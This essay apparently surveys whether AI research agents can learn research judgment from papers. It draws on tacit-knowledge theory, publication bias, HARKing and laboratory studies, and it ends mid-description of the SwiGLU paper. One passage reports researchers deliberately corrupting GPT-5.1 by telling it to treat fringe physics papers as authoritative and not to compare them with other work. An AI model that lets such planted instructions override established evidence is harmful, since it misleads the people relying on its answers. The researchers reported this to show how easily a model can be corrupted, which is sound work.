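# Tacit and unrecorded research knowledge as a limit on learning research taste from text

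## Why might papers be too little to learn research judgment from?

Research taste, or research judgment, is the ability to choose good problems and experiments, read results correctly and know when to stop. Human scientists learn it over years from their own projects and the people they work with. Several companies and university groups now want AI systems to do research with little supervision, which would require the same ability. These systems learn largely from text, so how good their judgment can become depends partly on how much of what researchers know has been written down, and on whether the systems can work out the rest.

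Suppose a researcher has run a new method for training a neural network twice, both times with worse results than the old method, and must decide whether to drop it. With ten years in the field, she would consider how much such results vary between runs by chance, whether settings tuned for the old method had put the new one at a disadvantage, and whether the training curve had the shape that usually means a bug. She might remember similar ideas that did poorly at small scale but worked well at large scale, or a colleague at another laboratory who tried something similar last year and gave up. She would also think about what else she could do with the computing time. Papers sometimes report the variation between runs, but they seldom mention abandoned attempts like the colleague's, and if she drops her method, there will probably be no paper about it either.

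A language model is a program trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, its training corpus. Training compares each prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, so the model learns the patterns in the corpus. Developers then train it further. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which someone must have written. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that score well, which requires a way to score actions but no written example of the right answer. A research agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that plans, runs and interprets experiments over many steps.

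*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives the most exact definition of taste, as judgment about choices where only later work shows which option was better. At a fork in a project with history h, a model chooses between two candidate directions. Both are then carried to completion, and a measure U scores the evidence each produces. A model with good taste picks the direction c with the higher expected outcome, E[U | h, c], before any of that evidence exists. Its score is the share of forks at which it picked the direction that did better. Both directions have to be tried because the outcome of a single one also depends on luck and execution. A researcher who drops a method and then succeeds with another has not shown that dropping it was right. Papers mostly report the direction that researchers took, so even an honest and complete account of a project would lack the other direction's outcome, which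 this test requires.

Other writers use "taste" differently. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word for the ability to pick out important problems, tell trustworthy results from doubtful ones and recognise when a line of work is going nowhere. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses it for the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. A model could be good at spotting such ideas and still not know what to do after two bad runs.

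### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that papers are too little is usually made in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Good research judgment depends on a certain body of knowledge.
2. That knowledge is absent from public text.
3. A model trained on text cannot acquire what the text lacks.
4. No other source can replace it.

Together, these four premises imply that language models will not acquire good research judgment. The conclusion requires all four, and different evidence is relevant to each.

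One could test whether judgment needs the missing knowledge by supplying it and seeing whether decisions improve. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu and the Harvard engineer Venkatesh Narayanamurti suggest training one model only on what worked in some field, training another on what worked and what did not, and giving both the same benchmark. A clear win for the second model would support the idea that judgment needs this knowledge. A draw would be harder to interpret, since the failures might be useless or the first model might already have inferred them.

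A natural way to test whether public text lacks this knowledge is to audit papers. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) took 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers and checked each against the relevant paper. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. But these requirements concern how to repeat a finished experiment, and a person can judge well whether an experiment was worth running without knowing details such as its learning rate.

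The claim that a model cannot acquire what a text lacks is ambiguous, and much of the dispute depends on which meaning is intended. A text may lack knowledge in the sense that it never states it, or in the stronger sense that it contains no trace of it. In the first sense, the claim is false. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gives the plainest counterexample, which is language: understanding it takes some tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words, and models have evidently acquired that much. According to the same paper, it is unclear whether they can acquire every form of tacit knowledge. In the stronger sense, the claim is close to a truism, but the argument then also requires that papers contain no trace of the missing research knowledge, and an audit of what papers state cannot establish that.

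Training models on the traces that research judgment leaves tests whether they can learn taste from them. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses the traces of institutional decisions, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses citation counts. Both conclude that models can learn taste from these data, but the data record what institutions select and colleagues cite, which need not be the best decisions.

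The remaining claim is that no other source can supply what papers leave out. Testing it requires checking each possible source: peer reviews, experts' written reasons, company records and the experiments that agents run themselves. Some of these sources are new. Liu and colleagues point out that when a researcher works through a coding agent, the session already contains the instructions, intermediate results and abandoned directions as text. They think journals for negative results failed because documentation was a separate chore that nobody rewarded. Session logs require no extra work from the researcher.

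### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

"Absent from public text" covers at least three situations, and what would help in one is no use in another.

Papers leave out some research knowledge because no one has ever put it into words. An experienced researcher can see that a result looks too clean, or that a curve has the wrong shape, without being able to say fully how she knows. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought such knowledge could not be turned into statements at all, but the sociologist Harry Collins, who divides tacit knowledge into several kinds, thinks some of it could be. Longer papers would not help much, so a model would have to learn from many decisions and their outcomes, more or less as she did, or from her choices rather than her explanations of them.

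Other knowledge is passed on in speech. Georgescu and Narayanamurti describe it moving between technicians and researchers over lunch, at poster sessions and over a beer. When a postdoc leaves or a technician retires, the group loses part of it. This knowledge has already been put into words, so recording conversations or interviewing people could capture it. That is technically trivial but may be socially difficult, since people are often frank at a poster session precisely because nobody is taking notes.

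A great deal of research knowledge is written down but private, such as laboratory notebooks, run logs, internal reports and code. In the blog post *The Unwritten Half of Scientific Research*, a self-described beginner in machine learning complains that key details are kept in private repositories and Slack messages, and suspects some authors of withholding them to keep a lead. Georgescu and Narayanamurti agree that know-how is a competitive advantage that companies and academic groups have little reason to share. They add that even the published literature is only partly open. About 35% of the publications in Dimensions, a large index of research, are open access, and adding the publishers with known AI deals brings the share to a little under half. Getting access to the rest, and to private records, takes permission, money or a change in the law, but no advance in machine learning. An organisation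 that owns such records can already use them.

The knowledge behind a single decision can fall into all three categories. The researcher's two poor runs are on a disk in her laboratory, she decided to give up during a conversation in a corridor, and her sense that the curve looked wrong exists only in her head.

### The corpus as the output of a filter

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent defence of this worry in their position paper, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They argue that scientific publishing selects for conclusions over process, for positive results over negative ones, and for ideas that fit prevailing theory over ideas that challenge it. A model trained on the literature therefore learns from a filtered selection of what scientists know. Their running example is the search for solid electrolytes for batteries.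 Researchers in that field know which synthesis routes keep producing unwanted phases that the published protocol does not acknowledge, which conductivity measurements are artefacts of the sample's shape, and which families of material several groups have tried and quietly set aside. The literature gives a model the cleaned-up results without the reasoning behind them.

It is easy to see how such a filter could mislead. Suppose ten groups try a training method, two see an improvement, and only those two publish. A model that learns from the papers meets two attempts and two successes. Told of a researcher with two poor runs, it would have some reason to put them down to bad luck and advise her to carry on. (Then again, the literature on publication bias is public too, and a model that has absorbed it might discount accordingly.)

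Bisht and colleagues argue that more of the same data cannot make up for what papers omit. Letting the model search the literature doesn't help either, because a search only gives it access to what is already recorded. They draw on a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on previously unpublished failed chemical syntheses, and it chose conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. They also cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li, which found that language models in a simulated discovery task could extend known results step by step but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a corpus filtered for success cannot learn from it when to give up.

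That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Ding and Li showed that certain models were bad at giving up, but not that a lack of published failures was the cause, and models have improved a great deal since. The chemistry result does show that failures carry useful information, but one laboratory's archive was enough to supply it, which suggests that other sources can make up for what the published record omits. Bisht and colleagues also think this is possible. They recommend public peer reviews as training data for judgment, a registry in which AI systems must enter each hypothesis before testing it, annotated video of laboratory work, and physical simulators in which a model can fail without running a real experiment. They object to training on the literature alone, and only in the natural sciences. They do not dispute that AI systems can make discoveries autonomously in mathematics,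 where a proof checker can check a result within seconds.

They also argue that a model that learns a field's consensus will be biased against results that contradict it. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal diffraction pattern that theory ruled out and who won a Nobel Prize for it 29 years later. They say a statistical model would likely have discarded the finding. That may be true, but Shechtman's fellow scientists were hostile to it for years, even though they had ample tacit knowledge.

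In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi observes that systems that predict or recommend research topics are trained on research that somebody eventually carried out and published. Researchers had considered a wider set of ideas beforehand, which strategy, funding and publication bias then narrowed. For learning judgment this is arguably the more serious loss, because judging means choosing among options and the rejected options are missing from the data. Khosrowi calls this only a potential drawback, however, and describes a partial workaround. Sourati and Evans (2023) used the public record of who had worked on what, and with whom, to estimate which ideas researchers were likely to reach unaided, so they could look for promising ideas outside that range.

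### Judgment as one more skill

In 2024, before these papers appeared, the research group Epoch AI published interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers (Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*). Two of them raised the same worry, that poorly documented work might be missing from training data. One said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical paper would not mention. The other spoke of reverse-engineering chip designs to write faster code for them. Owen thought it unclear whether such gaps were a major obstacle. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and not on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

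An incident Anthropic describes has since served as a rough test of the undocumented cluster problem. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag as the cause and confirmed a fix. By trying things, it could find what the papers had left out. Choosing which problem to work on can't be checked so quickly, and whether an agent can make up for missing knowledge there is still an open question.

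Anthropic's essay suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability", one that systems fail at for a time and then get good at, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He bases this on AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer.

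Both are extrapolating, and neither explains where the missing knowledge would come from, though they don't have to if the trend holds. The comparison with jokes makes the problem look a little easier than it is, because the internet has far more jokes with explanations than abandoned experiments with explanations of why they were stopped. Anthropic itself acknowledges that the judgment separating a competent researcher from a great one might not come from more computing power and data.

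The optimistic view also does not require papers to be enough, since a model might learn judgment from its own experiments or from records that the public never sees. Part of Anthropic's evidence is a test using 129 points in its own staff's working sessions where the human researcher had taken a detour. Successive Claude models got better at proposing the next step at those points. The sessions provide a record of research decisions, written as the work happened, that no journal has published.

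## What kinds of tacit knowledge are there, and which could a text-trained model acquire?

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, developed his theory of tacit knowledge to explain how scientists make discoveries. His best-known claim is that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist, for example, keeps her balance without being able to say how, and she may even be wrong about how she does it. According to *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966), a rider who starts to fall must steer towards that side, in a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of her speed divided by the angle of the lean. Telling a cyclist this rule would not help her much, and nobody learns to ride by memorising it.

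Polanyi's explanation is that we attend to one thing by relying on others. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on many small features, most of which she could not list. Polanyi called her awareness of the features subsidiary and her awareness of the face focal. He thought that attending to the features disrupts the recognition, much as a pianist can paralyse himself by concentrating on his fingers. Tacit knowing is the step from the features to the whole. He argued that all knowledge depends on tacit knowing at some point, because a reader must still understand and apply even the most explicit instruction.

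Polanyi applied this to research judgment. He wrote that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. He also used a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, in which a scientist who knows what she is looking for has no problem to solve, and one who doesn't know cannot look for it. He thought that only a tacit sense of the hidden answer could explain how scientists recognise problems. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (2022) replies that the puzzle can be solved without tacit knowing, because a person can know exactly which question she is asking without knowing the answer, though this leaves open how she knows which questions are worth asking.

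Polanyi's own examples suggest that a machine might be able to acquire such knowledge from text. Medical students learn to make out shapes in lung X-rays after weeks of struggling, although no teacher could have told them how. Polanyi also describes an experiment in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks but could not identify the syllables that preceded them. They had learned from examples something that nobody had told them and that they could not explain to anyone else, and a neural network learns in roughly the same way.

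Success therefore depends on whether the learner gets suitable examples. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, says that diagnosticians and taxonomists acquire much that they could not learn from books. He was thinking of textbooks, which list the symptoms of a disease. A learner might acquire more from a corpus with many case reports than from textbooks.

### Collins's division

Harry Collins thinks Polanyi conflated several reasons why knowledge goes unspoken. Collins separates them in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* and summarizes the result in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

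Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise that a newcomer needs to hear something. Collins sets this kind apart because anyone who took the trouble could write it down, at least a piece at a time. Newcomers can't easily tell it from the other kinds, because until somebody writes it down they must learn it from a person who has it.

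Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks that people could in principle make this explicit too, because bodies are mechanisms. Polanyi's formula for balancing is useless to a human cyclist, but a robot with faster reactions might be able to ride by following it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community's way of doing things. *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, a Knowledge Problem blog post about Collins's book, gives the example of riding in traffic, which requires understanding unspoken conventions that vary from place to place. Collins sees no way to make this knowledge explicit, but he claims only that small steps from what we know now will not do it, and he allows that some genius may explain the social tomorrow.

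Research skills can be sorted in the same way:

| Skill | Mainly | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that a published method works only with a setting the paper omits | Relational | Somebody knows the setting and could write it down |
| Pipetting a few microlitres accurately | Somatic | The skill lies in the thumb's pressure and timing |
| Reading a loss curve, a plot of a model's error during training | Somatic, on the perceptual side | An expert sees that the shape is wrong before she can say why |
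| Knowing whose results to trust | Collective | Reputations and standards of proof belong to the field, which keeps revising them |
| Judging whether an improvement is large enough to build on | Collective | No written threshold settles every new case |

The labels are rough, since Collins says that all three kinds usually occur together. A machine could do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf can vary before it counts as bad takes collective knowledge. Reading a loss curve likewise draws on relational knowledge, such as knowing from a colleague that a sudden spike on a particular cluster usually means one of its computers is faulty.

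The philosopher Tim Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that Collins has classified tasks rather than knowledge. If engineers build a robot that rides a bicycle by the formula, Collins counts human cycling as less tacit than before, although what cyclists know hasn't changed. The objection helps separate how hard a skill would be to make explicit, which is Collins's question, from whether a learner could pick it up from text, explicit or not, which is what matters for a language model. A skill that is hard to explain may still be learnable from text. Speaking a language is collective knowledge, the kind Collins thinks most resistant to explanation, yet it is what language models have learned best.

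### Learning by taking part

Collins argues that people can acquire collective knowledge only by taking part in the community that has it. He starts from Wittgenstein's point that no rule contains all the rules for its own application. Someone continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will usually say 10, but among chanting sports fans the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?" A further rule about when to give each answer would raise the same difficulty. The community's practice determines which answer is right, and because that practice changes, a person has to stay in touch with it to keep getting things right. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, compares the individual to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid around it.

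Collins thinks that taking part consists largely of talking. In slides for a talk, he describes Madeleine, a woman who had never fed herself or reached out for anything, yet spoke eloquently and was highly literate. He concludes that language can link people to practices their bodies cannot perform. Collins himself is not a physicist, but after decades among gravitational-wave researchers, he has twice passed for one in tests where members of one group try to imitate members of another.

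This makes his position friendlier to language models than one might expect, and in 2024 he conceded a good deal. Older AI programs followed rules that programmers had extracted from experts. Neural networks, he wrote, undergo "something much closer to human socialisation", because they find patterns that people have already put into language. He calls this implicit supervision. (He also admitted that he was not up with the latest technical developments.)

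Collins thought models still lacked a restricted upbringing. A child learns from a few people who agree about what things are called, and a doctoral student joins a small group that agrees about what is worth reading, whereas a model reads everybody. Reading everybody works for learning English, because nearly everyone who writes is fluent, but it fails for learning about a subject, because writers contradict one another and many are wrong. Collins adds that a baby miraculously able to read, and given nothing but the internet, would fare no better, so his argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious. But he treats text as less sorted than it is. Articles come with authors, journals, citations and replies, which students also use to decide what to take seriously.

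*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues against the idea of collective knowledge. It claims that Collins's argument, like older philosophical talk of shared presuppositions, confuses a logical claim about what understanding requires with a factual claim about what groups possess. It proposes an alternative that is social but not collective. If that is right, a newcomer has no common stock of knowledge to absorb and can learn only from what other people do and say. How much of that is written down is an empirical question.

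### The paper that physicists ignored

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) apply the argument to one part of research taste, deciding what not to read. In a 2014 study, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that radically criticised the ability of the standard laser-based detectors to detect the waves. One physicist called it "professionally done", but the group recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further.

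Collins asked why and compiled eight reasons. His own was that training directs scientists' attention towards some journals and assumptions and away from others. The rest came from the physicists. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and had not seen this article or a similar one by him. He had little record of scientific accomplishment. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of people who cited each other. The style seemed wrong. The paper also looked like a typical cranky attack on relativity, a cause they considered long outdated.

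Collins and Thorne conclude that these criteria are almost entirely tacit, and that physicists acquire them through conversation in small groups to which language models have no access. Yet several of the reasons are matters of public record, since a database would show how little the author had published and who cites the journal. Collins and Thorne partly accept this, and allow that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from written sources alone. But they reply that such a model would measure how common an idea is, and would therefore rule out every new one. The physicists left some room for surprising ideas. One mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein, and the field had once given a hearing to Joe Weber's claim that his type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone believed. Collins and Thorne say that a wild idea is more likely to get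 a hearing if its author has earned respect. But there is plenty of evidence of a scientist's standing in print, so the Weber example does little to show that conversation teaches these criteria better than text.

Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, but did not show the fringe paper to any model. All of the models rejected the link, as one would expect on a question already settled in writing. Collins and Thorne then invented a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle set after an apocalypse. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes hoping for a car, the host opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the third. All 20 models tried in April 2025 advised switching. Collins and Thorne kept ten of the 14 human replies, and all ten said a survivor might prefer the goat.

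Collins and Thorne conclude from this that models seem to get cleverer only because people keep writing down more answers, and that models fail on questions nobody has discussed in writing. They expect models to solve the apocalypse puzzle once people have discussed it, but say this would not be evidence of better reasoning. That makes the claim hard to test on any one puzzle, though one could write a new variant for each new model. The general claim also fits badly with AI's later advances in mathematics, on which Patel bases his forecast, because those include results nobody had written down. Collins and Thorne make an exception for "hypernormal" sciences, in which everyone agrees on the procedures and progress consists of solving set puzzles. They might include mathematics, but that would make the exception a large one.

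A companion study, *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the original case. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 questions about two areas of physics, and two experts marked its answers out of ten. One question was whether the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, could be derived from the best way of packing objects. The model answered that such attempts had no theoretical basis. It scored between 7 and 9 on most questions. The researchers then uploaded ten papers from viXra, a server for physics outside the mainstream, and told the model to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with other work. Its marks dropped to zero or close to it.

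The researchers set out to show how easily someone could corrupt a model, and they did, but the corrupted model was following instructions. Without those instructions, it rejected the kind of fringe claim that, according to Collins, scientists learn to reject through long socialisation. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of mainstream material online in technical fields. If they are right, a model can learn much of the boundary between mainstream and fringe science from text.

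They also report asking a group of models to write up a detection by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none noticed that LIGO couldn't detect such a system. Both points follow from published physics, so these mistakes aren't evidence that the text was missing anything.

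### Polanyi's defender

The philosopher Charles Lowney (2026) thinks Collins draws his main distinction in the wrong place. In *The Rise of the Machine*, he defends Polanyi's view that tacit knowing occurs at every level, from perception and bodily skill up to language and social life. He argues that neural networks have a similar structure. They combine many inputs that are meaningless separately into a meaningful output, and repeated correction adjusts the combination, much as practice improves a martial artist's punch. The layers between input and output are too tangled for programmers to read rules from them.

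Collins holds that if a machine can do a task, people could have made the task explicit all along. Lowney disagrees because the machine may have acquired an ability that is just as hard to explain. He adds that people who set a fixed limit on what machines can do keep having to revise it. For example, Collins and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus both said that computers would not drive cars in traffic, but computers now do.

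If Lowney is right, a network can learn knowledge that nobody has made explicit, which weakens any inference from Collins's categories to the limits of language models. But even a network with a suitable structure needs the right training text. In Polanyi's account the learner combines clues, and a network can't combine clues that its training text lacks. Lowney also agrees that computers cannot yet do what people do with collective knowledge.

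### What a text states and what it encodes

Models could learn grammar from text even though authors state few of its rules. For example, English speakers say "a big red ball" and hardly ever "a red big ball". Few authors have mentioned this rule about adjective order, but nearly all follow it, so a model that learns to predict their next word learns to follow it too. Polanyi wrote that the way people use language "remains tacit".

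A text that never states a fact may still encode it, meaning that the text would probably have come out differently had the fact been different, so that a learner could in principle work back from the one to the other. Encoding comes in degrees, and information theory offers a measure of it. Let J be an expert's verdict on a paper, either "follow up" or "ignore", and let T be everything a learner has read, including that paper. The mutual information between them is

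I(J; T) = H(J) − H(J | T).

Here H(J) is the uncertainty about the verdict before reading the text T, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(J | T) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading T. Mutual information is therefore the average reduction in uncertainty about the verdict from reading the text. It is zero if the text and the verdict are statistically independent, and H(J) if the text fully determines the verdict.

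The data-processing inequality limits what a learner can infer about expert verdicts from text. If the learner's answer M depends on the verdict J only through the text T, then I(J; M) ≤ I(J; T), meaning the answer cannot contain more information about the verdict than the text does. Suppose experts follow up half of a large set of papers, so that H(J) is one bit, and that for each paper the text leaves a 10% chance that the likelier verdict is wrong. The remaining uncertainty is then about 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. A learner with only this text can match the experts on at most 90% of the papers, even with unlimited computing power.

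A real learner may fall well short of this ceiling, because text can contain information that the learner cannot extract, just as an encrypted message is useless to anyone who cannot break the code. The ceiling also applies only to learning from text, so an agent that runs its own experiments may have a higher one. Finally, the ceiling limits agreement with the expert, who may be wrong. A model could match the physicists' verdicts poorly and still predict better than they do which papers will prove important, although there would also be a limit to what it could learn about importance from text.

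### Which kinds leave a trace in usage

Grammar is unusually easy to learn from text, because every sentence contains many examples of it and nearly all writers agree on it. Research decisions appear in text far less often, and researchers agree about them less.

A model could infer some relational knowledge from what texts do state. In Collins's study of laser builders, one crucial detail was the length of an electrical lead, and a model that could apply enough circuit theory might have worked out why it mattered. Insiders' descriptions of their work can also reveal their assumptions. Collins and colleagues found that models made bizarre suggestions about gravitational-wave detection, which apparently did not account for the fact that a large interferometer cannot be turned to face another way. Physicists seldom need to say this, but any description of a detector with arms kilometres long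 implies it. A contaminated batch of reagent or a faulty machine in one cluster is easy to record, but if nobody who knows about it does so, other texts will carry almost no information from which a model could recover it.

Text carries little somatic knowledge in the strict sense, such as the feel of pressing a pipette with the thumb. To judge an experiment, however, a model mainly needs to know how large pipetting errors tend to be and how they affect the results, and papers do contain evidence about that. Madeleine likewise could talk well about things she had never done. Loss curves are easier still, because a curve is a series of numbers and developers can give a model exactly what the expert looks at. But they may lack expert commentary on the curves. Polanyi's medical students had teachers who could tell them whether they had read an X-ray correctly, whereas a published curve seldom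 comes with an expert's account of what she first suspected and whether she was right.

Collins expects text to fall short on collective knowledge, but written usage conveys some of it very well, especially knowledge of language. Researchers show whom they trust by whom they cite, whose results they build on without checking, and how they phrase their doubts. Models trained on journal placement have also learned something of what fields value. What researchers ignore is harder to learn from, because a physicist who decides that a paper is not worth reading writes nothing about it. Collins and Thorne point out that most published papers get few citations or none, so the lack of response to a crank's paper looks much like the lack of response to a sound but dull one.

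Text also lags behind conversation. Collins and Thorne describe scientific knowledge as passing from talk into print while a consensus forms. A model can learn from print how a field settled a dispute ten years ago, and perhaps which early signs were associated with the ideas that lasted. But it cannot learn what physicists are saying this month about a rival group's data unless someone has written it down.

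Collins and Thorne accept that training models on speech may soon be technically possible, and they imagine a model listening among gravitational-wave physicists, as Collins did. Like Collins, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They also consider regular training on speech dangerous, because nobody would control whom the models listened to in the way that expert groups control who joins them. These difficulties are real, but they concern hearing the right people in the right order, which a developer could in principle arrange without making the model a member of an expert group.

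## What do papers leave out about how the research was done?

Scientists write papers once they know how the work turned out, so a model that learns from papers learns from accounts written in hindsight. The best-known complaint about this is *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964), a BBC talk by the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Peter Medawar. He argued that the paper is a fraud because it "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, not because scientists report false facts or draw dishonest conclusions.

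Medawar criticized the standard format of a biology paper. The author describes the field, acknowledges that others have partly reached the same conclusions, explains the methods (which Medawar didn't object to) and then lists results without comment. Only in the discussion does she ask whether the results mean anything, as if she hadn't considered the question before. Medawar traced this format to John Stuart Mill's view that scientists gather facts without prejudice and let a theory grow out of them. He thought nobody could work that way. An experimenter starts with a guess about what will happen, and the guess determines which observations matter, which methods she discards and which experiments she does. If the paper leaves out the guess, readers can't see why she made those choices, and making them well is most of research taste.

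Medawar wanted authors to put the discussion first and to admit that hypotheses come from imagination. He followed this advice in his own talk, which opened a BBC series with a hypothesis and left the evidence to others. The BBC's *Programme Index* (1964) describes the later talks as scientific case histories that test his hypothesis.

### What observers found in laboratories

In the late 1970s, sociologists began observing scientists in laboratories. Knorr-Cetina, in *New developments in science studies*, reviews six such studies, including her own of plant protein research in Berkeley and one by Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar of a brain-science laboratory in La Jolla. Their most consistent finding, in her view, was that scientists' choices depended on local circumstances. Scientists might choose between a filter and a centrifuge based on speed, energy use or who had access to the machine.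 They worked with the chemicals in stock and the skills of the technicians they had. Their criteria also changed during the work, so a group might start a project because it promised to save energy and then take no interest in what its chemicals cost.

Scientists also used discussion to settle what their data showed. In Knorr-Cetina's own study, they had to negotiate with the rest of their field over whether points on a graph formed two straight lines or a single curve with a peak. Once they agree that the points form a curve, readers of the paper see them that way.

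Latour and Woolgar studied how such doubts disappear. They sorted scientific statements into five types, from open speculation to facts so familiar that nobody says who found them. They described laboratory work as a struggle to move statements up this scale by removing their qualifications. Someone who reads only the final statement learns what the field accepts, but not how doubtful the claim looked when researchers had to decide whether to pursue it.

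Much of what papers leave out was written down elsewhere. According to *writing and laboratories*, a summary of their study, Latour and Woolgar saw a large notebook on every bench, and technicians who wrote down figures whenever they were not handling instruments. The historian Frederic Holmes used such notebooks to follow scientists almost day by day, including Hans Krebs, the biochemist who worked out how cells make urea. In *Laboratory Notebooks*, an article that reproduces pages from Krebs's records, Holmes advises historians to trace how thought, observation and experiment were interwoven instead of looking for single moments of insight. He believed such narratives could dispel the illusion of a logical course towards an inevitable conclusion if they were not compressed too much, according to *In search of that Eureka moment*, a Times Higher Education review of his last book. Holmes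 also found that the chemist Antoine Lavoisier was much less sure of himself in private than when he announced his theories.

Even notebooks have gaps, and Holmes could supplement Krebs's with interviews. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on meetings at several molecular biology laboratories. The scientists did much of their reasoning about surprising results in discussion with each other, often by analogy with other experiments. A notebook of procedures and measurements would contain little of this reasoning.

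These studies show that papers omit the reasons for many choices, but some of those reasons are not worth learning. If a chemist used the centrifuge because the filter was broken, a model gains almost nothing from knowing it. Knorr-Cetina argues that no small set of criteria governs scientists' choices, and that nobody could predict those choices from the circumstances alone. If that is right, it would be hard to extract general rules of good judgment from laboratory records. This is less of a problem for an agent working in a particular laboratory, because its users can tell it which machines are free and what supplies are in stock. The agent needs those facts when it makes the decision, and no training corpus could have contained them.

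### Hypotheses that come after the results

Putting the hypothesis at the front of the paper, as Medawar wanted, shows only what the author believed when she wrote the paper, and she may not have believed it when she began the research. In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr named the practice of hypothesising after the results are known, which he defined as presenting a hypothesis based on or informed by one's results as if one had held it beforehand. His survey data suggested that researchers commonly did at least some forms of this and widely thought it improper.

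Suppose a researcher tries a new training method on 20 unrelated tasks. The method does nothing, but on each task there is a 5% chance that luck alone will produce an improvement that passes her statistical test. The chance of at least one such improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. She gets one, on legal contracts. Contracts are full of references to earlier clauses, so she decides that the method must help a model connect distant passages. In her introduction, she explains why distant references are hard, predicts that the method will help with contracts, and leaves out the other 19 tasks.

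Her paper presents the result as confirming an idea she already had, when in fact the result suggested the idea. A reader who trusts the paper will put the risk of a false positive at 5% when it was 64%, and will think she reasoned her way to a correct prediction. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) quotes Kerr's summary that the practice "translates Type 1 errors into theory", a Type 1 error being a false positive. In machine learning, according to the same paper, the practice may involve testing various ideas against a benchmark and publishing only the most promising. Researchers can also choose the benchmark or the measure of success after seeing the results.

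Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Kerr suspected that it does more harm than good but called the question complex. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, argues that twelve harms Kerr proposed are misconceived, wrongly blamed on the practice or lacking in evidence. That dispute is about damage to science, but even if every published claim is true, such papers mislead someone learning research judgment about where hypotheses come from and how often they survive a test.

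Nobody knows how common the practice is in machine learning. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) calls it a recurrent trend and hypothesizes that rapid progress and fierce competition encourage it. Individual cases are hard to document because a well-executed rewrite leaves no sign in the finished paper. Authors occasionally say where an idea came from. The podcast Nullius in Verba's notes to an episode on Medawar's talk point to a 2021 article in consumer research on disorder and getting rid of possessions. The article's authors say in a footnote that Marie Kondo, the writer on tidying, inspired them to declutter their homes and to do the research.

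### A paper with no explanation

A well-known machine-learning paper makes no attempt at such a story. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested changes to one component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The component, a feed-forward layer, takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer replaced the first step with a gated version, in which the layer computes two different products from x, applies the function to only one of them, and multiplies the two together entry by entry. With a function called Swish, this gives the layer known as SwiGLU:

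SwiGLU layer(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

Here W, V and W₂ are learned matrices and ⊗ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The gated layer has three matrices where the old one had two, so Shazeer made each a third narrower to keep the comparison fair.

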